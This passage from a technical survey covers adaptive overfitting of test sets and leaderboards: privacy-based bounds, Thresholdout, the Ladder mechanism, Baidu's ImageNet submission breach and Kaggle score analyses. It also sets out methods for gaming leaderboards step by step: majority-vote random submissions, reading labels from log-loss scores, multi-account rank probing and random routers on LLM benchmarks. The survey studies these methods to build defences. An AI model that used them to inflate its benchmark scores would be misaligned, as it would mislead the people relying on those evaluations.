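leaving out constants and logarithms. Dwork and colleagues first proved this with τ to the power 5/2, and *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) tightened the link between privacy and overfitting. Going from 1,000 questions to a million now multiplies the data needed by about 32, compared with 1,000 for exact averages.

The number of test examples needed falls further if the analyst adapts only a few times. Dwork and colleagues give a method that needs about r·log k / τ² examples when the k questions come in r batches and each batch depends only on answers to earlier batches. A team that tests 10,000 settings, studies the scores and then tests 10,000 more has r = 2, so r·log k is about 20, while √k is 141. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) stresses that the analyst must know a good upper limit on r beforehand to choose the right method.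 A competitor who changes one thing after every score has as many batches as submissions, so this method doesn't help.

### Why no method can do much better

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive questions using a test set of n examples. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about n², which matches what the noise method achieves. For a test set of 10,000 examples, n² is 100 million questions. Both results, like most of modern cryptography, assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

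The proofs use fingerprinting codes, which were designed to combat film piracy. A distributor gives each customer a copy with its own pattern of hidden marks. If a group of customers combines its copies into a pirate version, the distributor can trace at least one of them. In the proofs, the questions correspond to the marks and the examples in the sample correspond to the pirates. If the organiser's answers are accurate and depend only on those examples, the tracing procedure identifies one of them. The analyst leaves that example out of the next questions and repeats the process. Once only a handful of examples remain unknown, the analyst can easily find a question that the organiser will answer badly. Hardt and Ullman's code needs about n² questions for each example, or n³ in all. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive code that traces almost the whole sample with about n² questions in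 total.

An organiser could avoid this limit by inspecting how a question treats examples outside the sample. The analyst prevents this by using one-way functions to encrypt the question, so that each example contains the key only to its own part. The proofs also require high-dimensional data, because a large sample of simple data would closely resemble the full distribution and every question would be safe. With about n² or more dimensions, the limit holds even for an organiser with unlimited computing power, without any cryptographic assumption. For data with fewer dimensions, a method by Dwork and colleagues can answer a number of questions exponential in n, but its running time is exponential in the number of dimensions.

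The analyst in these proofs is very different from a Kaggle competitor. Hardt and Ullman's analyst knows the distribution D completely but not which examples the organiser drew from it. The theorems show that a guarantee covering every possible analyst must be weak, but not that ordinary analysts do any harm. The worst-case theory has changed little since. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) still gives √k as essentially the best possible growth.

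In *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) showed that a method without randomness can fail after roughly n questions. This applies to any organiser who only rounds scores. But the proof, which they obtained using ChatGPT, assumes an analyst with unlimited computing power and a strategy built for that particular method. Against an analyst with realistic computing power, a deterministic method can draw a few random bits from the sample, stretch them with a cryptographic generator, and do as well as one that adds truly random noise.

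### The reusable holdout

The noise method pays for every question, including those that do no harm. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a procedure called Thresholdout that pays only when the analyst has overfitted. The analyst has full access to a training set but can reach the holdout set, which plays the role of a hidden test set, only through the procedure. For each model, Thresholdout compares the score on the training set with the score on the holdout set:

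- If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training score.
- If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.

Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold so that the analyst cannot find its exact value by trial and error. It stops answering queries when the budget runs out.

With a threshold of 0.04, a model with an accuracy of 0.84 on the training set and 0.82 on the holdout set gets the answer 0.84. The analyst already knew that number and learns only that the two scores roughly agree, which is one bit of information. A model with 0.90 on the training set and 0.82 on the holdout set gets an answer such as 0.823, and the budget shrinks by one. Because of this protection, an answer can be wrong by about the size of the threshold.

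Under this scheme the number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of overfitted ones grows more slowly than n². But the constants are large. Taken literally, the theorem requires about 1.7 million holdout examples to keep 1,000 answers within ten percentage points of the truth at 95% confidence, and even then the guarantee ends at the first overfitted question. For 1,000 models fixed in advance, about 530 examples would be enough for the same accuracy and confidence.

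Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and chose much looser ones for a simulation. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples with 10,000 features each and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst picked the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. An ordinary holdout set gave a reported accuracy of over 63%. With Thresholdout, the analyst did not overfit to the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was within about the threshold of the true accuracy. In a second run, 20 of the features were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The simulation shows that Thresholdout can work at ordinary sample sizes, but it covered only one kind of analyst.

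Competition organisers often cannot use Thresholdout unmodified, because entrants upload only predictions for the test examples, which leaves no training score to compare with the test score. But the theorem holds for any candidate estimate, so entrants could send their own validation score with each submission.

### The Ladder, step by step

Blum and Hardt designed their leaderboard rule, the Ladder mechanism, for competitions. It keeps the best error rate shown so far and changes it only when a new submission is clearly better. Before the contest, the organiser chooses a step size η. For each submission, the rule then works as follows:

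1. Compute the submission's error on the test set.
2. If the error is lower than the displayed best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, display the old best again.

The table follows one competitor through six invented submissions with η = 0.01.

| Submission | Error on the test set | Error needed for a change | Displayed best |
|---|---|---|---|
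| 1 | 0.2537 | any | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2461 | below 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.2712 | below 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2368 | below 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.2312 | below 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.2245 | below 0.23 | 0.22 |

Submission 2 was better than the first and submission 3 was worse, but the competitor sees 0.25 both times and cannot tell them apart. On an ordinary leaderboard, the competitor would have learned something about the test answers from both scores. The competitor also loses useful information, because the displayed score did not change when submission 5 improved on submission 4 by half a point, which may have been real progress.

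### Why the best score is easier to protect

The hardness theorems apply to an organiser who must give an accurate answer to every question. A leaderboard has only to show how good the best submission so far is. Blum and Hardt accordingly measure its leaderboard error, which is the largest difference, at any point in the contest, between the displayed score R_t and the true loss of the best model submitted up to then:

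max over t of | min over i ≤ t of L_D(f_i) − R_t |.

The proof bounds how much a competitor can learn from the leaderboard. Errors lie between 0 and 1, and each change lowers the displayed error by at least η, so with η = 0.01 it can change only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. A list of the submissions that changed the displayed error, with the new values, records everything the competitor has seen. For t submissions this list takes at most (1/η + 2)·log₂(4t/η) bits. With η = 0.01 and 1,000 submissions, that is about 1,900 bits, compared with about 13,300 bits for exact scores on 10,000 examples. For a million submissions, the Ladder's list grows to 2,900 bits and the record of exact scores to 13 million.

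A short record means a short list of models that the competitor could possibly have submitted, and the union bound works again once the list is short enough. Blum and Hardt obtain

Pr( | min over i ≤ t of L_D(f_i) − R_t | > ε + η ) ≤ exp( −2ε²n + (1/η + 2)·log₂(4t/η) + 1 ).

A smaller step size η gives a finer display but a longer record. The best compromise makes both η and the error about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The number of submissions, k, appears only inside the logarithm, so the organiser would not need to limit it.

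With η = ε = 0.01, the bound requires about 9.5 million test examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that displayed scores are within 0.02 of the true scores after 1,000 submissions. For a million submissions, it requires 14.6 million. If the 1,000 models were fixed in advance, about 13,000 examples would be enough for the same guarantee. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, gives a rule of thumb that omits constants and logarithms, in which a step of 0.1 requires 1,000 examples and a step of 0.01 requires a million.

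Zheng also simplified the rule by dropping the required margin and keeping the rounding. With a rounding step of 0.01, accuracies of 0.636 and 0.644 both appear as 0.64. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* keeps the margin and drops the rounding. Both versions are harmless because they still limit how often the displayed score can change.

Extra accounts are harder to deal with, since a competitor with M accounts has M displays to learn from. Zheng's bound on the error grows with the cube root of M, and a competitor who opened a new account for every submission would see every score rounded to the nearest step. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team. This method does not depend on who owns which account.

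### Versions without a step size and with noise

An organiser may not know the right step size before the contest, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new submission with the current best example by example and computes s, the standard deviation of the differences in loss. The displayed score changes only if the error falls by more than s/√n, which corresponds to a significance test at roughly the 0.15 level. If two classifiers disagree on 200 of 10,000 examples, s is about 0.14, and the new one's error must be more than about 0.14 percentage points lower. If they disagree on 2,000 examples, it must be more than about 0.45 points lower.

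Blum and Hardt call the test heuristic because it assumes a model chosen independently of the test set. Zheng found a way around it in which the competitor submits a list with equal numbers of ones and zeros, then swaps one 1 with one 0 in each new submission. If the swap corrects both predictions, the error falls by 2/n while the required improvement is only about 1.4/n, so the displayed score changes and reveals two answers. Correcting a single prediction would lower the error by 1/n, which only equals the required improvement, so the displayed score would not change. A fixed step avoids this weakness because no small change can pass it.

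Blum and Hardt replayed a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs with this automatic version of the Ladder. The contest had 200 teams, 1,785 usable submissions and 12,000 test examples, of which 3,600 were public. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with only a few places changed in the top ten. Those changes mattered little, because only two of the nine submissions that followed the public leader differed significantly from it on the private set after a correction for multiple comparisons. The replay shows that the Ladder would not have distorted this contest. It does not show whether the Ladder prevents overfitting, because the entrants had built their submissions while watching Kaggle's scores and had hardly overfitted.

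In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) adds random noise both to the comparison with the previous best score and to the released score. This reduces the worst-case error from about n^(−1/3) to about n^(−0.4). With n = 10,000 test examples, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the error falls from 4.6 to 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point for models fixed in advance. Hardt also proves that no rule can improve on n^(−1/3) if its released scores stay close to the actual test scores.

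It is not known whether the n^(−0.4) error rate can be improved. Hardt shows that an accurate leaderboard can be used to answer a small number of general statistical queries. The analyst hides a query inside a model and gives the model a slightly larger artificial advantage with each submission until the leaderboard has to announce a new best score, which reveals the answer. With an accuracy of α = 0.01, about 10,000 submissions yield answers to 33 queries. A more accurate leaderboard would therefore also bring progress on the general problem of answering statistical queries, at least for small numbers of them, and that problem has resisted improvement. Hardt nevertheless conjectures that n^(−1/2) is possible.

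In Hardt's simulations, noise with a standard deviation of about 3/√n was enough, which is less than the theorem requires. The code measures agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, so for 10,000 examples this noise is about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. That would still be much larger than the differences between leading teams in most contests.

### What the bounds say about ordinary competitors

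A competitor who makes five submissions a day for 90 days could get 450 scores on a public set of 3,000 examples. If the competitor had fixed all 450 models in advance, every public score would lie within 4 percentage points of the model's true score, with 95% confidence. For models chosen adaptively, the standard bound on the error is about √(k/n) for k submissions and n examples, which gives 39 points before constants. An attack that combines many random submissions by majority vote can reach an error of that order. The theory therefore allows anything from a barely noticeable adaptivity gap to one that makes the public leaderboard worthless.

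*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) reports that the worst-case bounds often failed to beat simply splitting the data into fresh parts, which discouraged people from using the new techniques. Its improved bounds come within small constant factors of what a deliberate attacker can achieve against certain methods, so better mathematics alone cannot remove most of the pessimism. That would also require an account of how ordinary analysts behave differently from attackers, which *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) describes as hard to formalise.

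Blum and Hardt argue informally that if competitors use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest model is well above their previous best, they behave as if the Ladder were in place, even though the platform shows them every score. This is plausible for a team that does most of its comparisons on a validation set, but less so where competitors keep every tiny gain, as an automated search may do. The argument also assumes a single score, and Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that the √k dependence can return when a benchmark reports many criteria. Early observers also disagreed about how much overfitting reuse caused in practice. In 2014 Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle contests as clear evidence of it, while Blum and Hardt found almost no overfitting in the photo contest.

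Competition platforms have mostly kept to simpler protections than the Ladder, such as submission limits and rounded scores. Blum and Hardt hoped that someone would try the Ladder in a real contest, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) has since used a version that returns only one bit in experiments with AI research agents. Kaggle's submission limit keeps the number of submissions, k, small, but even 450 are too many for a useful worst-case guarantee. Rounding helps against the majority-vote attack only if it is coarser than about 1/√n, or 0.016 for 4,000 examples. In 2015 Kaggle rounded scores to 0.00001, which would be coarse enough only for a public set of more than ten billion examples. Rounding to three decimals would still require a million examples.

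Theory gives much stronger guarantees for the private set. Competitors choose their final entries before they see any private score, so the bound for models fixed in advance applies. If 5,000 teams nominate two entries each and the private set has 7,000 examples, then with 95% confidence all 10,000 private scores are within about 3 percentage points of their true values. The guarantee does not cover late entries, which are submitted after the private scores are released.

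## Experiments that deliberately overfit a leaderboard

Researchers have deliberately overfit leaderboards to measure how much effort it takes to produce a large adaptivity gap, which worst-case bounds do not determine. They usually submit entries that contain no knowledge of the problem, so any public score better than chance comes from overfitting.

### Turning random guesses into a high score

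Blum and Hardt designed the standard attack on a yes/no task with accuracy as the score. The attacker needs no training data and never looks at a test example:

1. Submit a list of random answers and note its public accuracy.
2. If the accuracy is below half, flip every answer in the list, which turns 49.4% into 50.6%.
3. After k such submissions, make a final list by majority vote, giving each example the answer that most of the k lists give it.

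The accuracy of a random list on n examples has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), and its average distance from one half is 1/√(2πn). For n = 10,000 that is 0.4 percentage points, so after the flipping a typical list is right on 50.4% of the public examples. On any one of those examples, 1,000 lists cast about 504 correct votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is right when more than 500 votes are correct. That happens with probability Φ(4/16), or about 60%, where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. In general,

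public accuracy ≈ Φ( √(2k/(πn)) ).

The final list is still a random guess on new examples, with a true accuracy of 50%, so 1,000 submissions have produced an adaptivity gap of ten points. The leaderboard score depends only on k/n, the ratio of submissions to test examples. One submission for every ten examples gives a score of 60%, and one for every example gives 79%. Zheng ran the attack with 1,000 submissions on 1,000 examples, and the score rose from 0.5 to 0.8, as the formula predicts.

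When k is small compared with n, the gain is close to √(k/n)/π, about a third of the standard bound for adaptive submissions. With 450 submissions against 3,000 public examples, the attack would reach 62%. Changing one answer at a time is much slower at first. With n = 10,000, a thousand single changes to a random list would raise it to 55%, compared with 60% for the vote, and a hundred would raise it to 50.5%, compared with 53%.

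Blum and Hardt's experiment used 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which counted for the public leaderboard. Their version discards the lists that score below half instead of flipping them, which by the same calculation gives a public score of about 61% after 1,000 submissions. The attacker did not need to know which labels were public. On an ordinary leaderboard with scores rounded to five decimals, the final list's public error fell further below one half as submissions accumulated, while its error on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to one half.

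The Ladder shows a new score only when it clearly beats the competitor's previous best. Blum and Hardt strengthened the attack on it by voting only among lists that had changed the displayed score, but the attack still gained little. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach, so k random lists set only about log k records, leaving few lists to combine in the vote. The displayed score stayed within the largest error one would expect from k random lists, which is about 2.6 percentage points for 1,000 lists and 4,000 examples.

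An entry with 60% accuracy will not win a contest in which honest teams reach 90%, but a strong competitor can use the attack on only the hard cases. Suppose a legitimately trained model gets 90% of 10,000 public examples right but does no better than chance on 1,000 of them. In each submission, the competitor replaces the model's answers to those 1,000 with random ones. The attack depends only on differences between scores, so the formula applies with n = 1,000, and 1,000 submissions would raise accuracy on the hard cases from 50% to about 79%. Overall public accuracy would rise from 90% to nearly 93% with no improvement on new cases, and that gain is larger than the gap between the leading teams in most contests.

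Hiding the scores does not stop every attack either. Zheng describes an attack on a leaderboard that shows only exact ranks, based on each competitor's best score so far. An attacker with two accounts submits a random list of answers from the first account and the same list with one answer changed from the second. The account that ranks higher has the right answer for that example. The attacker then changes another answer in the better list, submits it from the lower-ranked account, and sees whether that account overtakes the other. Repeating this produces a perfect list after roughly one submission per test example.

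### Reading answers out of a log-loss score

Some scoring formulas give away far more than accuracy does. Log-loss, common in contests where entrants submit probabilities, is the average of −ln p over the test examples, where p is the probability that the entry gave to the correct class. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, illustrates the weakness with two test examples and three classes. The entry gives the first example probabilities of e⁻², e⁻¹ and the remainder (about 14%, 37% and 50%). It gives the second e⁻⁸, e⁻⁴ and the remainder (about 0.03%, 1.8% and 98%). The nine possible combinations of true answers then produce nine different scores:

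| | Example 2 is class 1 | Example 2 is class 2 | Example 2 is class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 is class 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| Example 1 is class 2 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| Example 1 is class 3 | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

A reported log-loss of 3.00 means that the first example belongs to class 1 and the second to class 2. Accuracy on two examples could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

With a larger test set, the attacker works out the labels of a few examples at a time. Every other unknown example gets equal probabilities for all classes, which adds a known amount to the score whatever its true class. The batches have to be small because the number of possible label combinations grows exponentially with batch size. Six examples with three classes have 729 combinations, and for seven Whitehill could not find probabilities that kept all the possible scores far enough apart to tell them apart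 after rounding.

Whitehill deliberately overfit the leaderboard of a 2017 Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening. In the first stage, the platform reported the exact log-loss on all 512 test images and allowed five submissions a day. Without training a model, Whitehill worked out every label in 98 submissions, about 20 days' worth, and reached a log-loss of 0.00000 and fourth place among 848 contestants, tied with several others. For comparison, a majority vote over 98 submissions scored by accuracy on 512 yes/no labels would get about 64% of the labels right.

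The organisers then added new images to the test set, so the 512 old ones made up a quarter of it. The public leaderboard still used only the old images, and Whitehill kept a perfect score for about two more weeks. In the final ranking, which covered the whole set, the entry fell to 225th because it gave equal probabilities to all three classes for every new image. It still finished ahead of more than 600 contestants, probably because the final score included the images whose answers had leaked. Whitehill recommends ranking competitors only on examples for which the platform has never reported a score. A private set that shares no examples with the public one meets this condition.

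Rounding scores is not a reliable defence. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) describes attacks that work when scores are rounded, have noise added, or both. One experiment recovered all 25,000 labels with 5,000 submissions. The paper suggests that organisers could score each entry on a random test subset of unknown size, or randomly change some test labels before scoring so that an attacker cannot be sure of any recovered label. Either change would also make honest entrants' scores less precise.

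### Where the Ladder fails on small test sets

Medical contests often have only a few dozen or a few hundred patients. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) used data of this size to test the version of the Ladder that uses a significance test to decide whether a submission is an improvement. Each task was to predict a number, and they scaled the error so that 1 meant no better than always predicting the average. They also shuffled the true values so that no feature had any real predictive power.

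The first attack was simple. It submitted a separate model for each feature, ranked the features by public score, and combined the best ones. On an ordinary leaderboard, the final model's public error fell as it included more features, while its error on the final test set rose. The Ladder resisted this attack well because it displayed the same score for long runs of submissions, which hid which features had done best.

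Their second attack tracks when the Ladder's displayed error changes. The attacker again submits one model per feature and notes which submission caused the last change. The feature in that submission fits the public examples unusually well, so the attacker keeps it, pairs it with each remaining feature in turn, again notes the last change, and so on. In a simulation with 1,000 features and 120 cases, about 40 of them public, ten rounds brought the displayed error down to about 0.4, although the expected error on new cases was about 1. Ten rounds take almost 10,000 submissions, so even a loose submission limit would have prevented this. The attack also worked on shuffled data from 628 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, where overfitting grew with each round and was worse when the significance test was less strict.

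This result is consistent with Blum and Hardt's theorem, which covers the Ladder with a fixed step and gives no useful guarantee for 40 examples.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues proposed LadderBoot, which adds noise to the displayed score. It draws a random sample of the public examples with replacement, computes the score on that sample, repeats this b times and displays the average. With b = 10 the noise was large enough to hide real changes in the score, but with b = 100 or 1,000 it was not. LadderBoot overfitted less than the plain Ladder in every setting they tried. An attacker can still defeat it by submitting each model many times and averaging the scores, unless the organiser rejects duplicates or limits submissions. As an illustration, Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that an organiser who now allows three submissions might safely allow 30 with the Ladder or 300 with LadderBoot.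 Hardt also added noise to the Ladder, and built a different attack that distinguishes the noisy version from earlier leaderboard rules, both in theory and in simulation.

### When many models can be the best

The Ladder works because a single score can improve by a clear margin only a limited number of times. Leaderboards for language models often report separate scores for reasoning, coding, translation and other tasks, and users weight them differently. Allouah and Duchi studied how much protection against overfitting remains in that case.

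Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and three models are submitted in turn, with error rates of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). With equal weights, the second model beats the first, with an average error of 0.4 against 0.5. A user who cares only about the second task prefers the third model, whose error on it is 0.1 against 0.4 for the second model. Each new model sets a clear record under some weighting, although the third has the same equal-weight average as the first. Allouah and Duchi define frontier capacity as the length of the longest possible sequence of models in which each beats all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some weighting. For a single score and a margin of 0.01, it is about 100. If users may weight d tasks however they like, it can grow exponentially with d.

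The consequence for the test set is a theorem. Let n* be the number of test examples needed to keep the best score accurate under every weighting after k adaptive submissions, with the accuracy and the confidence level held fixed. Then

- n* grows in proportion to log k, for any fixed number of tasks d;
- n* grows in proportion to √k, once d is at least a constant times log k.

In between, the penalty for adaptivity grows exponentially with d. The √k is the penalty for answering k arbitrary adaptive questions. The proof encodes an arbitrary question in each submission. The analyst gives the submission task scores that are certain to be the best under some chosen weighting, and shifts them all slightly by an amount that depends on the answer. The leaderboard has to report the best score for that weighting, so the analyst can read the answer from it. The √k penalty remains even if the leaderboard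 names only an approximately best model and gives no scores. Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to several tasks, with a rule that adds noise and keeps a new model's scores only if they clearly improve the best result under at least one weighting. This rule comes close to the limits in the theorem.

The theorem's constants are unspecified, so an organiser cannot use it to work out how many tasks are too many. In a simulation with 2,000 test examples and 4,096 submissions, Allouah and Duchi needed 36 criteria, about three times the base-2 logarithm of k, before the leaderboard exposed all the chance fluctuations in the attacker's random entries. The resulting error was more than four times as large as with a single weighting.

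They then attacked recorded results from four real language-model benchmarks. Their entries were routers, programs that use a random rule, fixed in advance, to send each question to one of two existing models, A and B. The archives already held both models' scores on every question, so evaluating a new router took almost no computation. Routing affects the score only on questions where A and B score differently, and choosing between them on those questions is like guessing a yes/no label.

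Allouah and Duchi divided each benchmark's questions into three parts. They used one part to choose A and B, one as the reused test set, and one, about twice as large as the reused part, for checking the results at the end. The attacker then submitted thousands of random routers and received one of two kinds of feedback:

- Single-score feedback showed a router's average only when it set a new overall record.
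- Task-profile feedback showed a router's score on every task, unless an earlier entry was at least as good on all tasks and better on one.

The attacker built a final router by majority vote among the promising ones. With single-score feedback, these were the routers that had set a new record. With task profiles, they were the displayed routers whose average beat the midpoint between A and B. A trial counted as producing a false winner if the final router ranked first among the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. Each benchmark had 250 trials, each with a different random division of the questions.

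| Benchmark | Tasks | Genuine models | Reused questions | False winners, task profiles | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 68 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 33 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 14 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 7 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. The routers, built from two strong models, still performed respectably with task profiles, with average held-out ranks between 2.6 and 5.7. The 90th percentile of the gap between published and held-out best scores averaged 8.4 percentage points with task profiles and 4.1 with a single score.

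Much of the difference comes from how many routers each kind of feedback exposed. On HELM Capabilities, the leaderboard showed an average of about 1,018 random routers when it gave task profiles, but only about two when it gave a single score. On HELM Lite, random routers almost never beat the best genuine model's average, so the single-score attacker learned practically nothing. The high single-score rates on the other three benchmarks probably come more from luck than from adaptation, since a router that sets the record among tens of thousands of random ones is by definition first on the reused questions. Requiring a clear improvement before showing anything reduced false winners on both kinds of leaderboard. With a margin of half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, they fell to 66.8% with task profiles and 8.4% with a single score, but larger margins also began to hide real progress.

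The attacks used 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on LiveBench, many more than a model developer would normally make. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh questions. Allouah and Duchi's results still weaken Blum and Hardt's argument that competitors who respond only to clear improvements are largely safe.

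### Baidu's extra submissions to ImageNet

Deliberate attacks show that overfitting is possible and how many submissions it takes, but not how often competitors do anything similar. Chaibub Neto and colleagues expect that most do not, and Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle contests. However, competitors have broken the submission limits that are supposed to prevent overfitting.

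In *Deep Image*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015) at the Chinese technology company Baidu announced a record top-5 error of 4.58% on the ImageNet image-recognition test, meaning that the correct label was missing from the system's five best guesses for 4.58% of the images. Google had reported 4.82% and Microsoft 4.94% earlier that year. The test server allowed two submissions a week, or about 47 between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. According to the organisers' statement on ImageNet (2015), the team made at least 200 submissions in that period from at least 30 accounts, including more than 40 in five days in March.

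The organisers described two ways this could have helped. The team could have picked the luckiest of many similar systems, and it could have let test results decide which methods to develop further. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) gives the size of the test set as 100,000 images, so an error near 4.6% has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. If all 200 submissions had come from equally good and unrelated systems, the best would have looked about 0.18 points better than it was. Similar systems make mostly the same mistakes, so the real benefit from luck was probably smaller. Luck could account for part of the 0.24-point lead over Google but probably not all of it. The second effect is adaptive overfitting proper, and nobody can calculate it without knowing what the team changed after each score.

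The organisers said the results were not directly comparable with those of other teams and asked Baidu not to use the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test* (2015) reported this as a disqualification and a one-year ban. Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for what he called a mistake. In a letter quoted by AIwire (2015), he also argued that no official rule limited the number of submissions, though he pointed to the notice about the limit on the upload page. Baidu later dismissed Wu, Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

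The organisers noticed the irregularities on 14 May, more than five months after the extra submissions began. A team with two or three accounts and a steadier pace would have been much harder to spot than one with thirty accounts and bursts of daily activity.

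## Public and private scores in the records of past competitions

Attacks and broken submission limits are rare. Researchers can use Kaggle's records, which include the public and private scores of every entry, to find out how much ordinary competitors overfit. If competitors had adapted heavily to the public sets, their public scores would be consistently better than their private ones.

Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores using Meta Kaggle, Kaggle's published database of contests and submissions. They kept classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline, then dropped any scoring formula used in fewer than ten of them. That left 120 contests: 34 scored by accuracy, 40 by AUC, 17 by mean average precision (a score for ranked lists of guesses), and 29 by two forms of log-loss. They studied the accuracy contests most closely. The chance variation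 in accuracy can be calculated from the score and the size of the test set, while the other formulas also require scores on individual examples, which the database lacks.

### Three tests on the accuracy contests

In their first test, Roelofs and colleagues plotted private accuracy against public accuracy for every submission, so entries with equal scores on both fell on a diagonal line. If overfitting were widespread, later submissions would keep gaining public accuracy while their private accuracy stalled, and the points would curve away from the diagonal. In 33 of the 34 contests, a straight line fitted to the points ran close to the diagonal.

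The second test used only the 10% of submissions with the highest public accuracy. These had probably gained most from test-set feedback, and inflated scores do the most harm among the top submissions. The table gives the results for the four contests with the most submissions. It also gives the results of the third test, which compares the gaps between public and private accuracy with those expected by chance.

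| Contest | Submissions | Public examples | Private examples | Top 10% of submissions | Gaps consistent with chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can we predict voting outcomes? | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | public and private agree | Roughly |
| Allstate Purchase Prediction | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | public about 1 point higher | No |
| TensorFlow Speech Recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | private about 1 point higher | First submissions only |
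| Cdiscount Image Classification | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | public and private agree | First submissions only |

The speech contest is the most informative of the four. Its competitors made almost eight submissions for every public example, enough for a single attacker using the majority-vote method to have recovered nearly all the answers to a yes/no task. Yet the leading entries did slightly better on the private set than on the public one, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. In the Allstate contest, the leaders did score higher on the public set than on the private one, but only by about a point, on a task where their accuracy was around 55%.

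For the third test, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often chance alone would produce a gap between a submission's public and private accuracy at least as large as the observed one. They took the number of mistakes the submission made on the full hidden test set and imagined dividing that set at random into a public and a private part. Suppose a submission makes 1,000 mistakes on 10,000 examples, of which 3,000 are public. A random division would put about 300 mistakes in the public part. If the public part contains only 270, the public accuracy is 91.0% and the private accuracy 89.6%. A gap at least that wide, in either direction, occurs in about 3% of random divisions, so the submission's p-value is 0.03. If chance alone caused the gaps, 3% of submissions would have p-values below 0.03, 10% below 0.1, and so on.

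A few contests came close to this pattern, but most had far too many small p-values. The top 10% of submissions deviated most from chance, and each team's first submission, made before the team had any feedback, deviated least, as adaptive overfitting predicts. A conference reviewer of the paper by Roelofs and colleagues suggested that it would be more precise to conclude that overfitting certainly exists but is mild.

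Even the first half of that conclusion is less secure than the p-values suggest. The calculation assumes a separate random split of the test set for each submission, but in a real contest all submissions share one split. If the public part happens to be slightly easy for a popular kind of model, thousands of near-copies built with the same software library will all get the same small p-value. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that such families of models caused the sudden jumps in their curves. Large test sets also give tiny p-values to gaps that may matter little in practice. In the Allstate contest, the standard error of the gap is about 0.24 points at 55% accuracy, so a one-point gap is about four standard errors. Choosing the top 10% by public score also favours entries that were lucky on the public set, so some excess would appear among the leaders even if nobody had adapted to it.

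The direction of the gaps is better evidence, because chance raises the public score as often as it lowers it, while adaptation only raises it. The p-values ignore direction, but Roelofs and colleagues also calculated, for the set C of all submissions to a contest,

mean accuracy difference = (1/|C|) · Σ (public accuracy − private accuracy).

In all but five contests, the mean gap between public and private scores lay between about −2 and +2 points, and these means were spread roughly evenly around zero. If overfitting had typically added even one point, the whole distribution would have shifted upwards. An average over all submissions can still miss overfitting at the top, since it includes many weak entries developed with little feedback. But the leaders' gaps between public and private scores were also small, typically less than one point.

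For the 86 contests with other scoring formulas, Roelofs and colleagues could only inspect the plots, most of which again followed the diagonal. The top entries varied more than in the accuracy contests, but without error bars it is unclear how much of that variation was noise.

### Five contests with large gaps

The five exceptions all had unusual test sets:

- In a contest on detecting floor surfaces with a robot, the organisers confirmed that the public and private parts did not come from the same distribution.
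- A contest on brain recordings had about 4,000 test examples, but all of them came from seven people.
- One contest had only 90 public examples.
- Two had small private sets, of 209 and 100 examples.

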